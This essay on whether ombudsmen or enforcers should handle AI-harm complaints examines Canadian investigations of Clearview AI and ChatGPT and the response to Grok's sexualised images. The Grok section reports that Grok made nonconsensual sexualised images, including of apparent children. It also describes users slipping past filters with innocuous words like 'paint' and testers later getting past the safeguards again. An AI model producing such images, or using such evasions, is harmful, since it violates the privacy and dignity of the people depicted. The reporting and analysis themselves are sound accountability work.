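# Ombudsman or enforcer: which institution should handle complaints about harm from AI systems

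## What ombudsmen and enforcement bodies do with a complaint

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies or firms and traditionally can only recommend a remedy. An enforcement body, or enforcer, is a public authority that can issue binding orders or penalties for breaking a law. People now bring complaints about artificial intelligence to both, because employers, lenders, police forces and welfare agencies use software to make or shape decisions, some of which are wrong or unlawful.

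It is often hard to know where to send a complaint about harm from an AI system. In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) reviewed the routes open to people harmed by AI systems, mostly in the European Union and the United States. They describe a patchwork that becomes more confusing when one system causes harm in several sectors. The choice matters because an ombudsman and an enforcer handle the same complaint quite differently.

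### The offices and their powers

The ombudsman originated in Sweden as something closer to an enforcer. In 1713 King Charles XII, who was in Turkey and had been away for almost thirteen years, appointed a Supreme Ombudsman to make sure that judges and officials obeyed the law, with power to prosecute those who did not. After a coup removed a later king in 1809, the new constitution gave parliament its own ombudsman on the same model, independent of the executive. According to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, the ombudsman at first either prosecuted or dropped the case. Over time the ombudsmen began to admonish officials for minor lapses instead, a practice parliament recognised in 1915, and their work shifted from punishment towards advice. The office received only about 8,000 complaints in its first hundred years.

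Finland copied the idea in 1919, but it spread little until after the Second World War. Denmark's first ombudsman took office in 1955, New Zealand's in 1962 and the United Kingdom's in 1967, and by 2009 more than 140 such offices oversaw public authorities. *Ombudsmen* (2009), a short history by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, attributes the spread to post-war concern for human rights, new constitutions, and welfare states whose officials affected daily life in more ways than the courts could oversee. That last reason bears on AI because the classic ombudsman exists for large bureaucracies that make many small decisions, and agencies tend to automate those decisions.

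British industries began setting up ombudsmen for their own customers in the 1980s. Gill and Hirst (2016), in *Defining Consumer Ombudsmen*, use "consumer ombudsman" for any such office that settles disputes between consumers and businesses over contracts and transactions. The best known is the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, created in 2000. The industry pays for the service, which is free to customers. A classic ombudsman mainly asks whether officials followed a proper process, while a consumer ombudsman also asks whether the outcome was fair and reasonable, which can go beyond what the law requires. Gill and Hirst relied on the literature and ten interviews, and they warn that practice may differ from what experts told them.

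Enforcement bodies have no common origin. They include the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the market surveillance authorities that supervise AI systems under the EU's AI Act. According to Pi and Proctor, the FTC can sue companies, win orders that stop a practice, sign long settlements that let it monitor a firm and fine the firm for repeat violations, and in some cases refund injured customers. An enforcer acts for the public at large and treats a complaint as information about a possible breach, whereas an ombudsman exists to settle the complaint.

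| | Classic ombudsman | Consumer ombudsman | Enforcement body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone who believes a public authority has wronged them | A customer, usually after first complaining to the firm | Usually anyone, but the authority chooses which cases to open |
| What evidence it can compel | The authority's files and officials' testimony | Documents from the firm; hearings are rare | Documents, data and testimony, by legal demand |
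| What it can impose | Nothing; it recommends, publishes and reports to the legislature | A remedy, usually with some money in it, that binds both sides once the customer accepts | Orders and penalties, sometimes refunds |
| Who can overrule it | The authority can decline; a court can review the ombudsman's decision | A court, on narrow grounds | A court, on appeal |

The outside checks in the bottom row protect the target of an enforcer better than a complainant before an ombudsman. The main check on an ombudsman is judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Kirkham (2021), in *The Ombudsman, Accountability and the Courts*, analysed the reported British cases about ombudsmen from 1978 to 2020. Very few challenges succeed, largely because so many claimants have no lawyer, and court is not a realistic option for most people. An ombudsman's decision against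 a complainant is therefore final in practice. For the target of an enforcer, Article 99(10) of the AI Act requires effective judicial remedies and due process when authorities use their powers to fine. Pi and Proctor count this among the Act's new rights for individuals, but it mostly protects whoever is facing the fine.

Some offices mix the two models, so an office's title is not a reliable guide to its powers. A consumer ombudsman whose decisions bind is a hybrid, as is Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman. In 2020 Finnish police used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse, with no limits on how long the data would be stored or who else might receive it. The ombudsman learned of this in 2021, when the police themselves reported a data breach, and ordered that the victims be told of the breach and that Clearview AI erase their data.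 Pi and Proctor present the case as a success for ombudsmen, but it relied on an enforcer's power to issue orders, so it doesn't show what an office that can only recommend would have achieved. Conversely, Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigates companies much as a regulator would but can only make recommendations.

### One rejected applicant

Ruth, an invented applicant aged 58, applies for a job in a city council's housing department. She sends the form at ten in the evening and receives a rejection eleven minutes later. The council's screening software, which the supplier trained on records of the council's past hires, marks down long gaps in employment, and Ruth has a six-year gap because she was looking after her mother.

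Most cases like hers end here. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a much-cited article in the sociology of law, described three things that must happen before any institution hears of an injury. The person has to recognise an experience as harmful (naming), hold someone responsible for it (blaming), and ask them for a remedy (claiming). In their example, asbestosis, shipyard workers for years took it for granted that a man who installed insulation would have trouble breathing after a decade. It became a disease they could claim for only when they stopped accepting this as normal. The article offers a framework and some hypotheses rather than new data, though the surveys it cites agree that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most of the rest drop out early. It also warns that making the later stages cheap and simple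 mainly helps people who have already got through the earlier ones, which applies directly to ombudsmen.

Ruth has little reason to name anything in a complaint, because she assumes that someone better applied. Pi and Proctor describe a similar real case at iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked isolated, and the pattern appeared only across all of them. People may not even know that a system exists. Pittsburgh ran a predictive policing algorithm from February 2017, and the public found out in October 2018 from a paper by university researchers.

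Suppose a friend at the council mentions the software to Ruth. She now blames the council, which is the deployer (the body that uses the system on people, not the one that developed it), and writes to ask it to reconsider. The council replies that its process is fair. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, she now has a dispute, and she can take it further.

Her first obstacle at an ombudsman is jurisdiction. If she had applied to a private company, a classic ombudsman could not have helped, and neither could a consumer ombudsman, since she bought nothing and has no contract. Even a complaint about a council may be excluded. British law, for example, keeps recruitment and other personnel matters away from the ombudsmen who oversee central and local government. If her country's ombudsman does accept the case, an investigator asks for the file and finds a score but no explanation of how the software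 reached it, because the supplier regards that as a trade secret. Teachers in Houston were refused for the same reason when they tried to check the algorithm that rated their work, and they had to sue. The investigator can still find maladministration without examining the model. It may be enough that the council never tested the software, never told applicants about it and gave nobody the job of looking at doubtful rejections. The report recommends an apology, a proper reading of Ruth's form and a review of the system. The council can accept all of this, accept the apology and keep the software, or refuse. If it refuses, the ombudsman can publish the refusal and tell the legislature, but can do nothing more.

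If Ruth complains to an enforcer, she must first pick the right one. Her case might belong to an equality body, which deals with discrimination, to a data protection authority, or in the EU to a market surveillance authority, where Article 85 of the AI Act allows individuals and groups to complain. Article 86 also entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk system's output affects their legal rights or socio-economic position, and the Act counts recruitment software as high-risk. The authority then decides whether to pursue the matter. Her complaint is most likely to stop at this stage, because the authority may file it with others like it and never rule on it. If the authority does investigate, it can obtain evidence that Ruth could not, including the supplier's documentation, the training data and the results for every applicant. It must also prove a breach of a particular law, since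 poor administration is not enough. The council or the supplier may appeal. The authority may eventually order changes to the software and impose a penalty, which goes to the state. Ruth may get nothing unless the law in question provides compensation or she sues for it herself.

So the ombudsman would probably do more for Ruth, and the enforcer would probably do more for the next applicant with a gap in her record, if either institution reaches a result.

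### Why anyone would follow a recommendation

In their 1992 book on responsive regulation, which drew on Braithwaite's fieldwork with mines, drug companies and nursing homes, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and get tougher only when that fails. A warning letter comes next, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its loss. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should be resolved at the base. The regulator's visible ability to escalate motivates firms to cooperate at the lower steps, a point Braithwaite repeats in a later summary, *Responsive regulation*.

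The argument assumes that there are several kinds of firm. Persuasion takes few resources and suits firms that mean to obey, which heavy punishment makes resentful, but a regulator who only persuades will fail to control a firm that considers only costs. Ayres and Braithwaite cited Chester Bowles, an official at the US price-control office during the Second World War, who reckoned that a fifth of firms would obey any rule, a twentieth would try to evade it, and the rest would obey as long as the threat to the evaders was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression, but the theory needs something like them to be true. The middle steps matter as much as the top one, because a regulator that can only close a company down can hardly do so over a modest breach, and the company knows this.

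In an earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite used the term "Benign Big Guns" for agencies that rely on persuasion but have strong powers to punish. If the idea is right, an enforcer that has issued few fines may be either weak or very effective, and we can't tell which by counting its penalties.

Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. A foreign AI supplier with no office in the country could well be such a firm. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that rewarding cooperation and punishing cheating is more likely to work where the regulator can bring the law into line with what those it regulates think is right.

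A classic ombudsman works at the base of the pyramid and has no stronger sanctions of its own. The theory therefore implies that agencies will follow its recommendations when a court, a parliament or an enforcer might step in, and will feel free to ignore them otherwise. But in Braithwaite's interviews, executives whose companies had been through public scandals valued a good name for its own sake, whether or not the scandal had cost them money. If agency officials feel the same way, a critical report may be sanction enough, though only real cases can show whether it is.

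### Five questions for any case

Ombudsmen's own statistics are not much help in comparing them. Amodu (2025) found that some British schemes publish the share of complaints they uphold, others customer satisfaction and others trends, which makes it hard to compare sectors. Satisfaction is especially hard to interpret because it varies with the outcome. Amodu cites 2013 evidence that 98% of people were satisfied with Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman when it upheld their complaint, compared with 57% when it investigated but did not uphold it. Five plainer questions apply to any case, whichever office handled it.

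1. Who surfaced the harm, meaning who brought it to the notice of a body that could act? It might be a victim, a journalist, a researcher, the deployer itself (as in Finland), or the office through an own-initiative investigation, which it opens without waiting for a complaint.
2. How long did a finding take? The software usually goes on making decisions in the meantime.
3. Did the addressee comply? For a recommendation this means accepting it and then carrying it out, and agencies sometimes do only the first. For an order it means obeying, perhaps after an appeal.
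4. What did the victims receive? A large penalty can sit alongside no redress at all.
5. Did the system change for everyone, including people who never complained? When British exam boards dropped the grades an algorithm had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments, the correction was general, though Pi and Proctor note that it could not make up for the distress or the opportunities that students lost to the delay.

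Several of the best-documented cases involve software far simpler than a modern AI model. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that claimed money back from welfare recipients, relied on averaging their income over the year. Such cases are easier to investigate in one respect, because anyone with access can read a simple rule, whereas even the people who built a machine-learning system may be unable to explain its output. But Ruth, from the outside, could not have told a formula from a neural network. Both can repeat one mistake across thousands of people before anybody complains, and complaints about both go to the same offices with the same powers. An office that needed years to stop a scheme whose arithmetic fits on a single page is unlikely to be quicker with an AI model. Success against a simple rule is weaker evidence of how an office would handle an AI model, because the investigators could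 read the rule.

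## Clearview AI and ChatGPT in Canada: joint investigations, different powers

Four Canadian offices supervise how private companies handle personal information. Under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal Privacy Commissioner works like an ombudsman, investigating, reporting and recommending. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own privacy laws for companies, and their commissioners can also issue orders. The four offices have jointly investigated two AI companies, using the same evidence in each case: first Clearview AI, which provides a facial recognition service, and then OpenAI, over ChatGPT.

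These joint investigations are about as close as real cases come to sending one complaint to an ombudsman and an enforcer at once. The comparison is still imperfect, because three of the four offices could have issued orders to either company, and nobody knows how the companies would have responded to the federal commissioner alone.

### After a company refuses

A company may lawfully reject the federal commissioner's recommendations. Once the commissioner has reported, the complainant can go to the Federal Court, which can order the company to change its practices and pay damages. The commissioner can go instead, with the complainant's consent, but only in cases someone else started. The court hears the matter afresh, so the commissioner has to prove the breach again.

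A provincial order reverses the burden, because the company must go to court to escape it. On most questions, the judge considers only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable.

The federal route is slow. The commissioner took Facebook to court in 2020 after it rejected recommendations that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. The commissioner lost in 2023 and won on appeal in 2024, and the case was still before the Supreme Court of Canada in October 2026 (Canadian Privacy Law Blog, 2026). Google has also refused recommendations, and the commissioner has asked the Federal Court to make it remove particular search results, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case*.

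### Clearview leaves, and refuses the rest

Clearview runs a crawler, a program that copies faces from public web pages such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, along with each page's title and address. A neural network converts each face to a vector of 512 measurements that together distinguish it from other faces. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system finds stored vectors that match it and returns the pictures with links to their source pages. The customers are mainly police forces and other government agencies. The database held more than three billion images in early 2020 and more than ten billion by late 2021, according to company figures cited in the ruling by the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2021). An Australian tribunal put it at 30 billion in 2023.

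Hardly anyone in that database knew they were in it, so few could have complained. Journalists exposed the harm in January and February 2020, when they reported on the scraping and on the Canadian police forces and companies that had used the service. The four offices opened investigations without waiting for a complaint, then merged them. On 3 July 2020, before anyone had recommended or ordered anything, Clearview told the offices that it had stopped doing business in Canada.

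The joint report came out in February 2021, a year after the investigation began. The offices found that Clearview had no purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. People had posted the pictures for other, mostly social, reasons. Clearview had taken them from third parties that did not know, some of which objected when they found out. The service could expose people to investigation or misidentification, although the great majority would never have any connection to a crime. The offices recommended that Clearview stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada, and delete those it had.

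Clearview did not answer the report. The offices wrote again in April 2021, and in May the company replied that it could not carry out the second and third recommendations because it was "simply not possible, merely from photographs" to tell whether someone was in Canada or Canadian.

At this point the federal commissioner had very few options left. The commissioner probably couldn't even go to the Federal Court, because the office had opened the case itself. Oddly, this rule makes it hardest for the commissioner to go to court over the AI harms that people are least able to notice and complain about.

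The three provinces could go further, and in December 2021 each turned the recommendations into an order. Before issuing its order, the British Columbia commissioner's office asked about the steps Clearview had agreed to take in Illinois, where it was being sued, to stop acquiring residents' faces and to block customers from searching them. Clearview said it could not do anything similar for British Columbia but did not say why.

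### The appeals

Clearview challenged all three orders, and each time the courts have agreed with the commissioners that provincial law applied to the company. The fullest account is the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's judgment of 18 February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), which dismissed an appeal from a first ruling in December 2024.

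Clearview's main argument was that it is an American company which left Canada in 2020. The three judges answered that a regulator keeps its power over a company's past conduct after the company leaves. In any case, the conduct had continued, because the crawler kept collecting faces from British Columbia as it did from everywhere else. Clearview also claimed that it could not tell where people were, but this weakened its case. As the law firm BLG's *Beyond BC* summarises the reasoning, a business that cannot exclude a province from its scraping depends on access to that province, which is a good reason for the province's law to apply.

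Clearview also argued that it did not need anyone's consent, because the law exempts "publicly available" information. The regulation gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples. The judges accepted the commissioner's view that social media pages are different because their users write most of the content. They were also not persuaded that selling to the police made Clearview's purpose law enforcement. Its purpose was commercial, and the company itself had argued that it was not responsible for what happened to people after a police search.

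On 8 May 2025, Alberta's Court of King's Bench had taken a different view of the exemption, holding that Alberta's version violated the Canadian constitution's guarantee of free expression. *Alberta Court Finds Sections of Privacy Law Unconstitutional* (Ahmad, Cassell and Walker, 2025) describes the ruling as the first constitutional test of those provisions. The judge reasoned that the definition excluded nearly everything on the internet, including pages people had posted without any privacy settings, and that it restricted search engines as well as Clearview. Canadian Lawyer reported that the court therefore struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers. BLG described the judgment as opening the door to data scraping and training AI models.

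Clearview still lost because a company also needs a reasonable purpose, and the judge agreed with the commissioner that Clearview had none. The Alberta Court of Appeal upheld that result on 4 December 2026, according to *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026).

Quebec's case moved more slowly. In March 2025 the Court of Quebec was still dealing with Clearview's request to keep parts of the file confidential, which it granted in part, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*. In 2026 the same court confirmed that Quebec's law applied to the company. Meanwhile, Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling, and the parties had filed their arguments by early June.

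### "Best efforts", and whether Clearview deleted anything

The British Columbia order has three terms. The first prohibits Clearview from offering customers in the province a service that uses images of British Columbians' faces. The other two only require it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting those images without consent and to delete the ones it has.

Clearview argued that nobody could enforce such wording. The commissioner had not told it to copy the Illinois measures or confirmed that copying them would be enough. The Court of Appeal replied that commissioners routinely use the phrase because it lets them fit the remedy to the company. On the court's reading, the order obliges Clearview to deal with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it can do. The company could no longer simply state that compliance is impossible, as it could in May 2021.

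But the order sets no deadline and does not specify a result that Clearview must achieve. If the company does not engage, the commissioner will need a court to compel it, and Clearview has said that its offices and servers are all in the United States. Quebec's order had stricter terms, giving Clearview 90 days, subject to an appeal, to destroy the vectors it had made from images collected without consent, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques*.

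There is no public sign that Clearview has deleted any Canadian's data. When the Quebec commission issued its order, it found that the company still held images from Quebec and was still collecting more. The British Columbia judges wrote in 2026 that the collection had continued since 2020, and no court or commissioner has since announced a deletion. This doesn't prove that Clearview has kept the data, since only the company could show what is on its servers, but its arguments in Britain also suggest that it has. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company, which is fighting a fine from Britain's data protection regulator, has argued that having to delete data could end its business.

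The orders have so far led to a series of favourable judgments and barred Clearview from returning to a market it had already left. The people in its database have received nothing from the commissioners' cases. A photographer has proposed a class action in Quebec, but it concerns copyright in the images.

### ChatGPT

The second investigation did begin with a complaint. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone complained that the company was collecting, using and disclosing personal information without consent. The four offices announced a joint investigation the next month, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026).

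The privacy commissioners reported on ChatGPT on 6 May 2026, after a three-year investigation. By then OpenAI had retired both of the models they examined, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. The Clearview report took a third as long, but that investigation concerned one product with one use, while this one covered everything from the training data to the wording of an automatic email. Still, three years is a long time in this industry, and a finding about a retired system can help people only by changing later ones.

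The offices accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but objected to how OpenAI did it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out their objections issue by issue. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from crawling public sources, including social media and discussion forums, where people discuss their health and politics and make claims about each other that may be false. The offices found this collection far too broad.

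OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices disagreed, because few people who posted something online before ChatGPT existed could have expected a company to train a model on it. The offices also found that OpenAI had not tested how accurate its models were about individuals, although the models could invent statements about them.

The investigation found that people can ask OpenAI to correct false statements ChatGPT makes about them. OpenAI first has to verify that the information is about the person asking. If it verifies this but cannot fix the error, it adds the person's details to a blocklist that keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers. Someone with a common name may not pass the verification, and if they ask what the training data contains about them, they might learn only that their name appears in it. OpenAI told the offices that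 it could not yet make a trained model forget a particular fact.

OpenAI disputed most of the findings but changed its practices. It told the offices that it now runs a filter to detect and mask names, phone numbers and other personal details before training. It said it had also set retention schedules, added web search so that users could check answers against sources, and begun testing models on factual questions about people. After further talks, it promised that within three months it would warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may review their chats and train on them. Within six months, it would make data exports easier to read, and test a measure to stop the models from giving out the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives. OpenAI also agreed to send the offices evidence of its progress every quarter until it had kept all its commitments.

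It is harder to say how much of this the investigation caused. OpenAI replaces its models every year or two for commercial reasons, and it faced privacy questions in other countries too. The evidence for most of the changes is also OpenAI's own account. The federal office's *Backgrounder* states as fact that the company has added new safeguards and retired the old models. The Alberta office published nearly the same text, but with "OpenAI has indicated" added in several of those places. The promised notices and quarterly reports are better evidence because they had dates attached and outsiders can check at least some of them.

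The four offices agreed that the complaint was well-founded but disagreed on whether OpenAI had now done enough. "Conditionally resolved" in the table means that an office will treat the matter as settled if the company keeps its promises.

| Office | Power over companies | Clearview | ChatGPT, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Recommends; can apply to the Federal Court in some cases | Recommendations only | Conditionally resolved |
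| British Columbia | Can issue orders | Order, December 2021 | Unresolved |
| Alberta | Can issue orders | Order, December 2021 | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Can issue orders | Order, December 2021 | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness and accuracy |

(The federal backgrounder lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec. The longer overview adds retention.)

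The offices attribute the split to differences between their laws. The federal commissioner read PIPEDA in what the overview calls a "pragmatic and flexible" way, and concluded that the filter had greatly reduced the risk and that the public now has a better idea of how companies train AI models. The British Columbia and Alberta laws are more specific about consent. Their commissioners concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for scraped data and could not do so, whatever else it improved. Quebec found that OpenAI had not properly documented how it informed people or obtained their consent, and that the privacy settings should have kept chats out of training unless the user chose otherwise.

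I find this explanation mostly convincing, but the office that found the promises sufficient was also the one that can only make recommendations. An ombudsman who declares a case unresolved has to admit that little more can be done about it.

None of the four offices issued an order. Quebec's commission will decide whether to issue one after watching what OpenAI does. The lack of an order is more surprising in British Columbia and Alberta, whose commissioners had found a breach that OpenAI could not fix. Taken literally, that finding leads to an order to stop offering ChatGPT in each province, but the commissioners chose to help monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Ayres and Braithwaite described this problem, in which a regulator's strongest sanction is too drastic for the breach. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, called OpenAI's neglect of privacy "very troubling" and asked legislators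 to modernise the law.

### Whether the federal commissioner should have order powers

Canadians were arguing about order powers long before either case. Supporters say that recommendations work only on companies that intend to behave well, because a company acting in bad faith loses nothing by refusing. Clearview fits that description fairly well. It ignored the report until the offices wrote again, and it did not explain why it could not do in British Columbia what it had agreed to do in Illinois. By then it had also left Canada and had no customers there to lose. OpenAI, which had many Canadian users and a public reputation to protect, negotiated.

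Yet after five years, the orders have not made Clearview delete anything either. They did make refusal expensive, because Clearview had to go to court in three provinces. The rulings there have established that a foreign company can't avoid Canadian privacy law by scraping from abroad. A federal recommendation could have led to those rulings only if somebody had complained and then sued.

The ChatGPT investigation is some evidence against the usual argument for an ombudsman, that companies speak more freely to one than to an office that might punish them. OpenAI supplied long written submissions, let the offices interview its employees and kept negotiating after it had rejected most of the findings, even though three of the offices could issue orders. One cooperative company doesn't settle the matter, but judging from these two cases, giving the federal commissioner the power to issue orders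 would probably reduce cooperation only slightly and would help most against companies with something to lose in Canada.

The federal government tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, less than six weeks after the ChatGPT report. The bill provides for penalties, but critics object that the way it enforces them would sideline an independent commissioner. Clearview's history lends that objection some support. The company's Canadian customers included the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, so an enforcer that answered to ministers would have had to pursue a supplier to the government's own police. That history is also a reason not to expect too much of penalties. Britain fined Clearview, and the company was still contesting the fine in October 2026.

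## Grok's sexualised images: responses by regulators and courts

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs that others had posted. Grok's developer, xAI, is an AI company founded by Elon Musk, and by then it had the same parent company as X. The altered images appeared almost at once in the same threads, where anyone could see them, whereas hardly anyone whose face was in Clearview's database could have known it. Journalists reported the images within days, so no regulator had to wait for a victim to complain. Within a month, authorities in Asia, Europe and North America had acted, with powers ranging from recommending a change to blocking the service.

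### Three million images and 126 removals

The fullest account of what happened is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok could make images from August 2024. Users could reach it through a chat inside X, on its own website and app, or by addressing the @Grok account in a thread, where its answers are public by default. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at keeping a person's real face when editing photographs. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Some users then found that innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the filters. On 28 December the @Grok account apologised for an image of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing.

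Outside estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced differ. News reports that the commissioner cites put the total at 1.8 million between 29 December and 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, used a sample to estimate about 3 million over the same eleven days, or roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. "Sexualised" can cover anything from a bikini to an explicit scene. The commissioner took no position on the number but noted that the companies did not deny that the images existed.

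X's own figure was much smaller. By 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. Canada has about half a percent of the world's population, so a crude estimate of its share of the images is 9,000 to 15,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 126 include only reported posts that X classed as child abuse material or intimate images made without consent. X was also running its own sweeps, and its definition may not have covered a picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore. Even so, an office that judged the problem by the number of reports would have thought it very small. People can only report pictures they come across, and many of the people Grok undressed probably never saw the images. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to produce a figure for Grok's own website and app.

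### What X changed, and why nobody can take the credit

The companies told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January they stopped the @Grok account from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image-making to paying subscribers. On 14 January they extended the filters to the other versions of Grok, and X announced the restrictions publicly. Their lawyers later gave a Dutch charity different dates, 4 January for stronger filters on images of children and 20 January for stronger filters on images of real people in revealing clothes. The companies said they had started their crisis procedure on 28 December, and the commissioner considered a wait of more than ten days too long.

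None of the authorities in the table had imposed a penalty by 14 January.

| Who acted | Main power | First formal step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Block the service | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | Access restored after promises of safeguards |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Opened a case on 12 January | Case narrowed on 14 October, still open |
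| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Recommend | Opened his own complaints on 15 January | Reported on 11 June; the companies refused to suspend the tool; not resolved |
| European Commission | Orders and penalties under the Digital Services Act | Opened proceedings on 26 January | No decision |
| Amsterdam District Court, in a case brought by the charity Offlimits | Order backed by daily payments | Offlimits filed its claim on 19 February | Order of 26 March; no publicly known appeal |

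Some of these responses came too late to have prompted X's announcement. The Canadian commissioner opened his complaints the day after it, the European Commission acted eleven days after that, and Offlimits had not yet written to the companies when X made the announcement. The remaining possible causes are the two blocks and Ofcom, which had contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later.

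But the best available measurement suggests that much of the improvement came earlier. AI Forensics, a non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images from the week around New Year and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10%. If the sampling was consistent, most of the drop came before the announcement of 14 January and probably followed the steps of 8 January, when Indonesia and Malaysia had not yet blocked Grok and Ofcom had only made contact. These figures are shares, so they do not establish how the number of such images changed. Some of the drop may also have come from users losing interest.

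X faced other pressures on 8 January. The press was covering the story heavily, X sells advertising and subscriptions, and its parent company was less than four weeks from becoming part of SpaceX. Fear of what regulators might do next probably mattered too. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a strong regulator to get results this way, without using its strongest powers. The effects of these pressures can't be separated after the fact, because press coverage makes a company more afraid of an investigation, and an investigation attracts more press coverage.

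Indonesia and Malaysia took the quickest and bluntest step, blocking Grok, but lifted their blocks in return for promises. A block stops the whole service, including its lawful uses, and a government that imposes one soon has to decide what it will accept in return for lifting it. A block also doesn't stop users elsewhere from making pictures of people in the blocking country.

### Evidence that the abuse continued

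On 16 January, two days after X's announcement, The Guardian reported that its journalists could still use Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. They could also post the videos on X, where anyone with an account could see them within seconds. Offlimits submitted the article to the Amsterdam District Court (2026), together with its own tests.

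The most damaging test came on 9 March, after Offlimits met the companies' lawyers and told them that people could still make such images. The lawyers had just written that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed it. Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing, and Grok made one without checking whether he had consented. Offlimits also obtained sexualised, though not explicit, pictures of a fictional girl who it said looked about 14. The judge found these harder to classify but thought they too left doubt about the safeguards.

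The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits's prompts inside X and that Grok had refused. They had not tried prompts that mentioned a child's age, because the law prohibits making sexualised images of children. This was a fair reason not to run the test, but the lack of a test weakened their claim to know that Grok could not produce such images. They also told the judge that no safeguard could be completely reliable, which was inconsistent with that claim.

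A test like this shows that a determined user could still get past the filters, but not how many people did. The only figure for the general trend came from X, which told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X did not give the baseline. If it was close to the outside estimates, the number of remaining violations was still very large. If X counted only the violations it detected, the figure may reflect changes in detection as much as changes in Grok's output. xAI gave no metrics for the separate website and app.

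### A recommendation to switch the tool off

Canada's commissioner finished the investigation in five months, faster than in the Clearview case and far faster than in the ChatGPT case. He relied on written submissions from the companies and on public sources, and he covered X and xAI in one report because the matter was urgent.

The companies mainly argued that users bore primary responsibility for the images because they wrote the prompts. They added that the use was personal and artistic and therefore outside the law. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, chosen how it would work, hosted it and run it as a business. An image of an identifiable person is personal information even when it is false, so making a sexual one requires that person's express consent, which the companies had no way of asking for. The commissioner accepted that checking consent might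 be impractical on a service of this size, and concluded that the companies should therefore have prevented the images from the start.

He recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine immediately, until they could show that the safeguards worked. He also recommended a formal process to anticipate privacy problems in new products, yearly audits by an independent third party, evidence of regular monitoring, and a progress report on clearer warnings and better testing before release. The companies disagreed with the findings and called a suspension unwarranted, but accepted the other four recommendations. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics.

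The companies accepted the recommendations that required staff time but refused the one that would have taken a product off the market. The commissioner recorded the complaint as well-founded and not resolved. He had opened the case himself, so, as with Clearview, he probably could not take it to the Federal Court. Four days later the government tabled Bill C-36, which provides for penalties.

In the ChatGPT case, the federal office was readier than its provincial counterparts to treat promises as enough. Five weeks later, it heard similar promises about Grok and declined to call the matter resolved, even conditionally. The reason seems to be a lack of evidence. The commissioner pointed out that the companies had described what their safeguards would do or aimed to do, but had not shown what they did. Without order powers, the office could refuse to call the matter resolved but could not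 make the companies act. If they arrive, the agreed audits and quarterly figures will be the first real measurements of whether the filters work.

### Why Ofcom's case stops short of xAI

Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom much stronger powers than the Canadian commissioner has. Ofcom can impose penalties and ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a platform or, in the most serious cases, internet providers to block it. But the Act covers only services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography.

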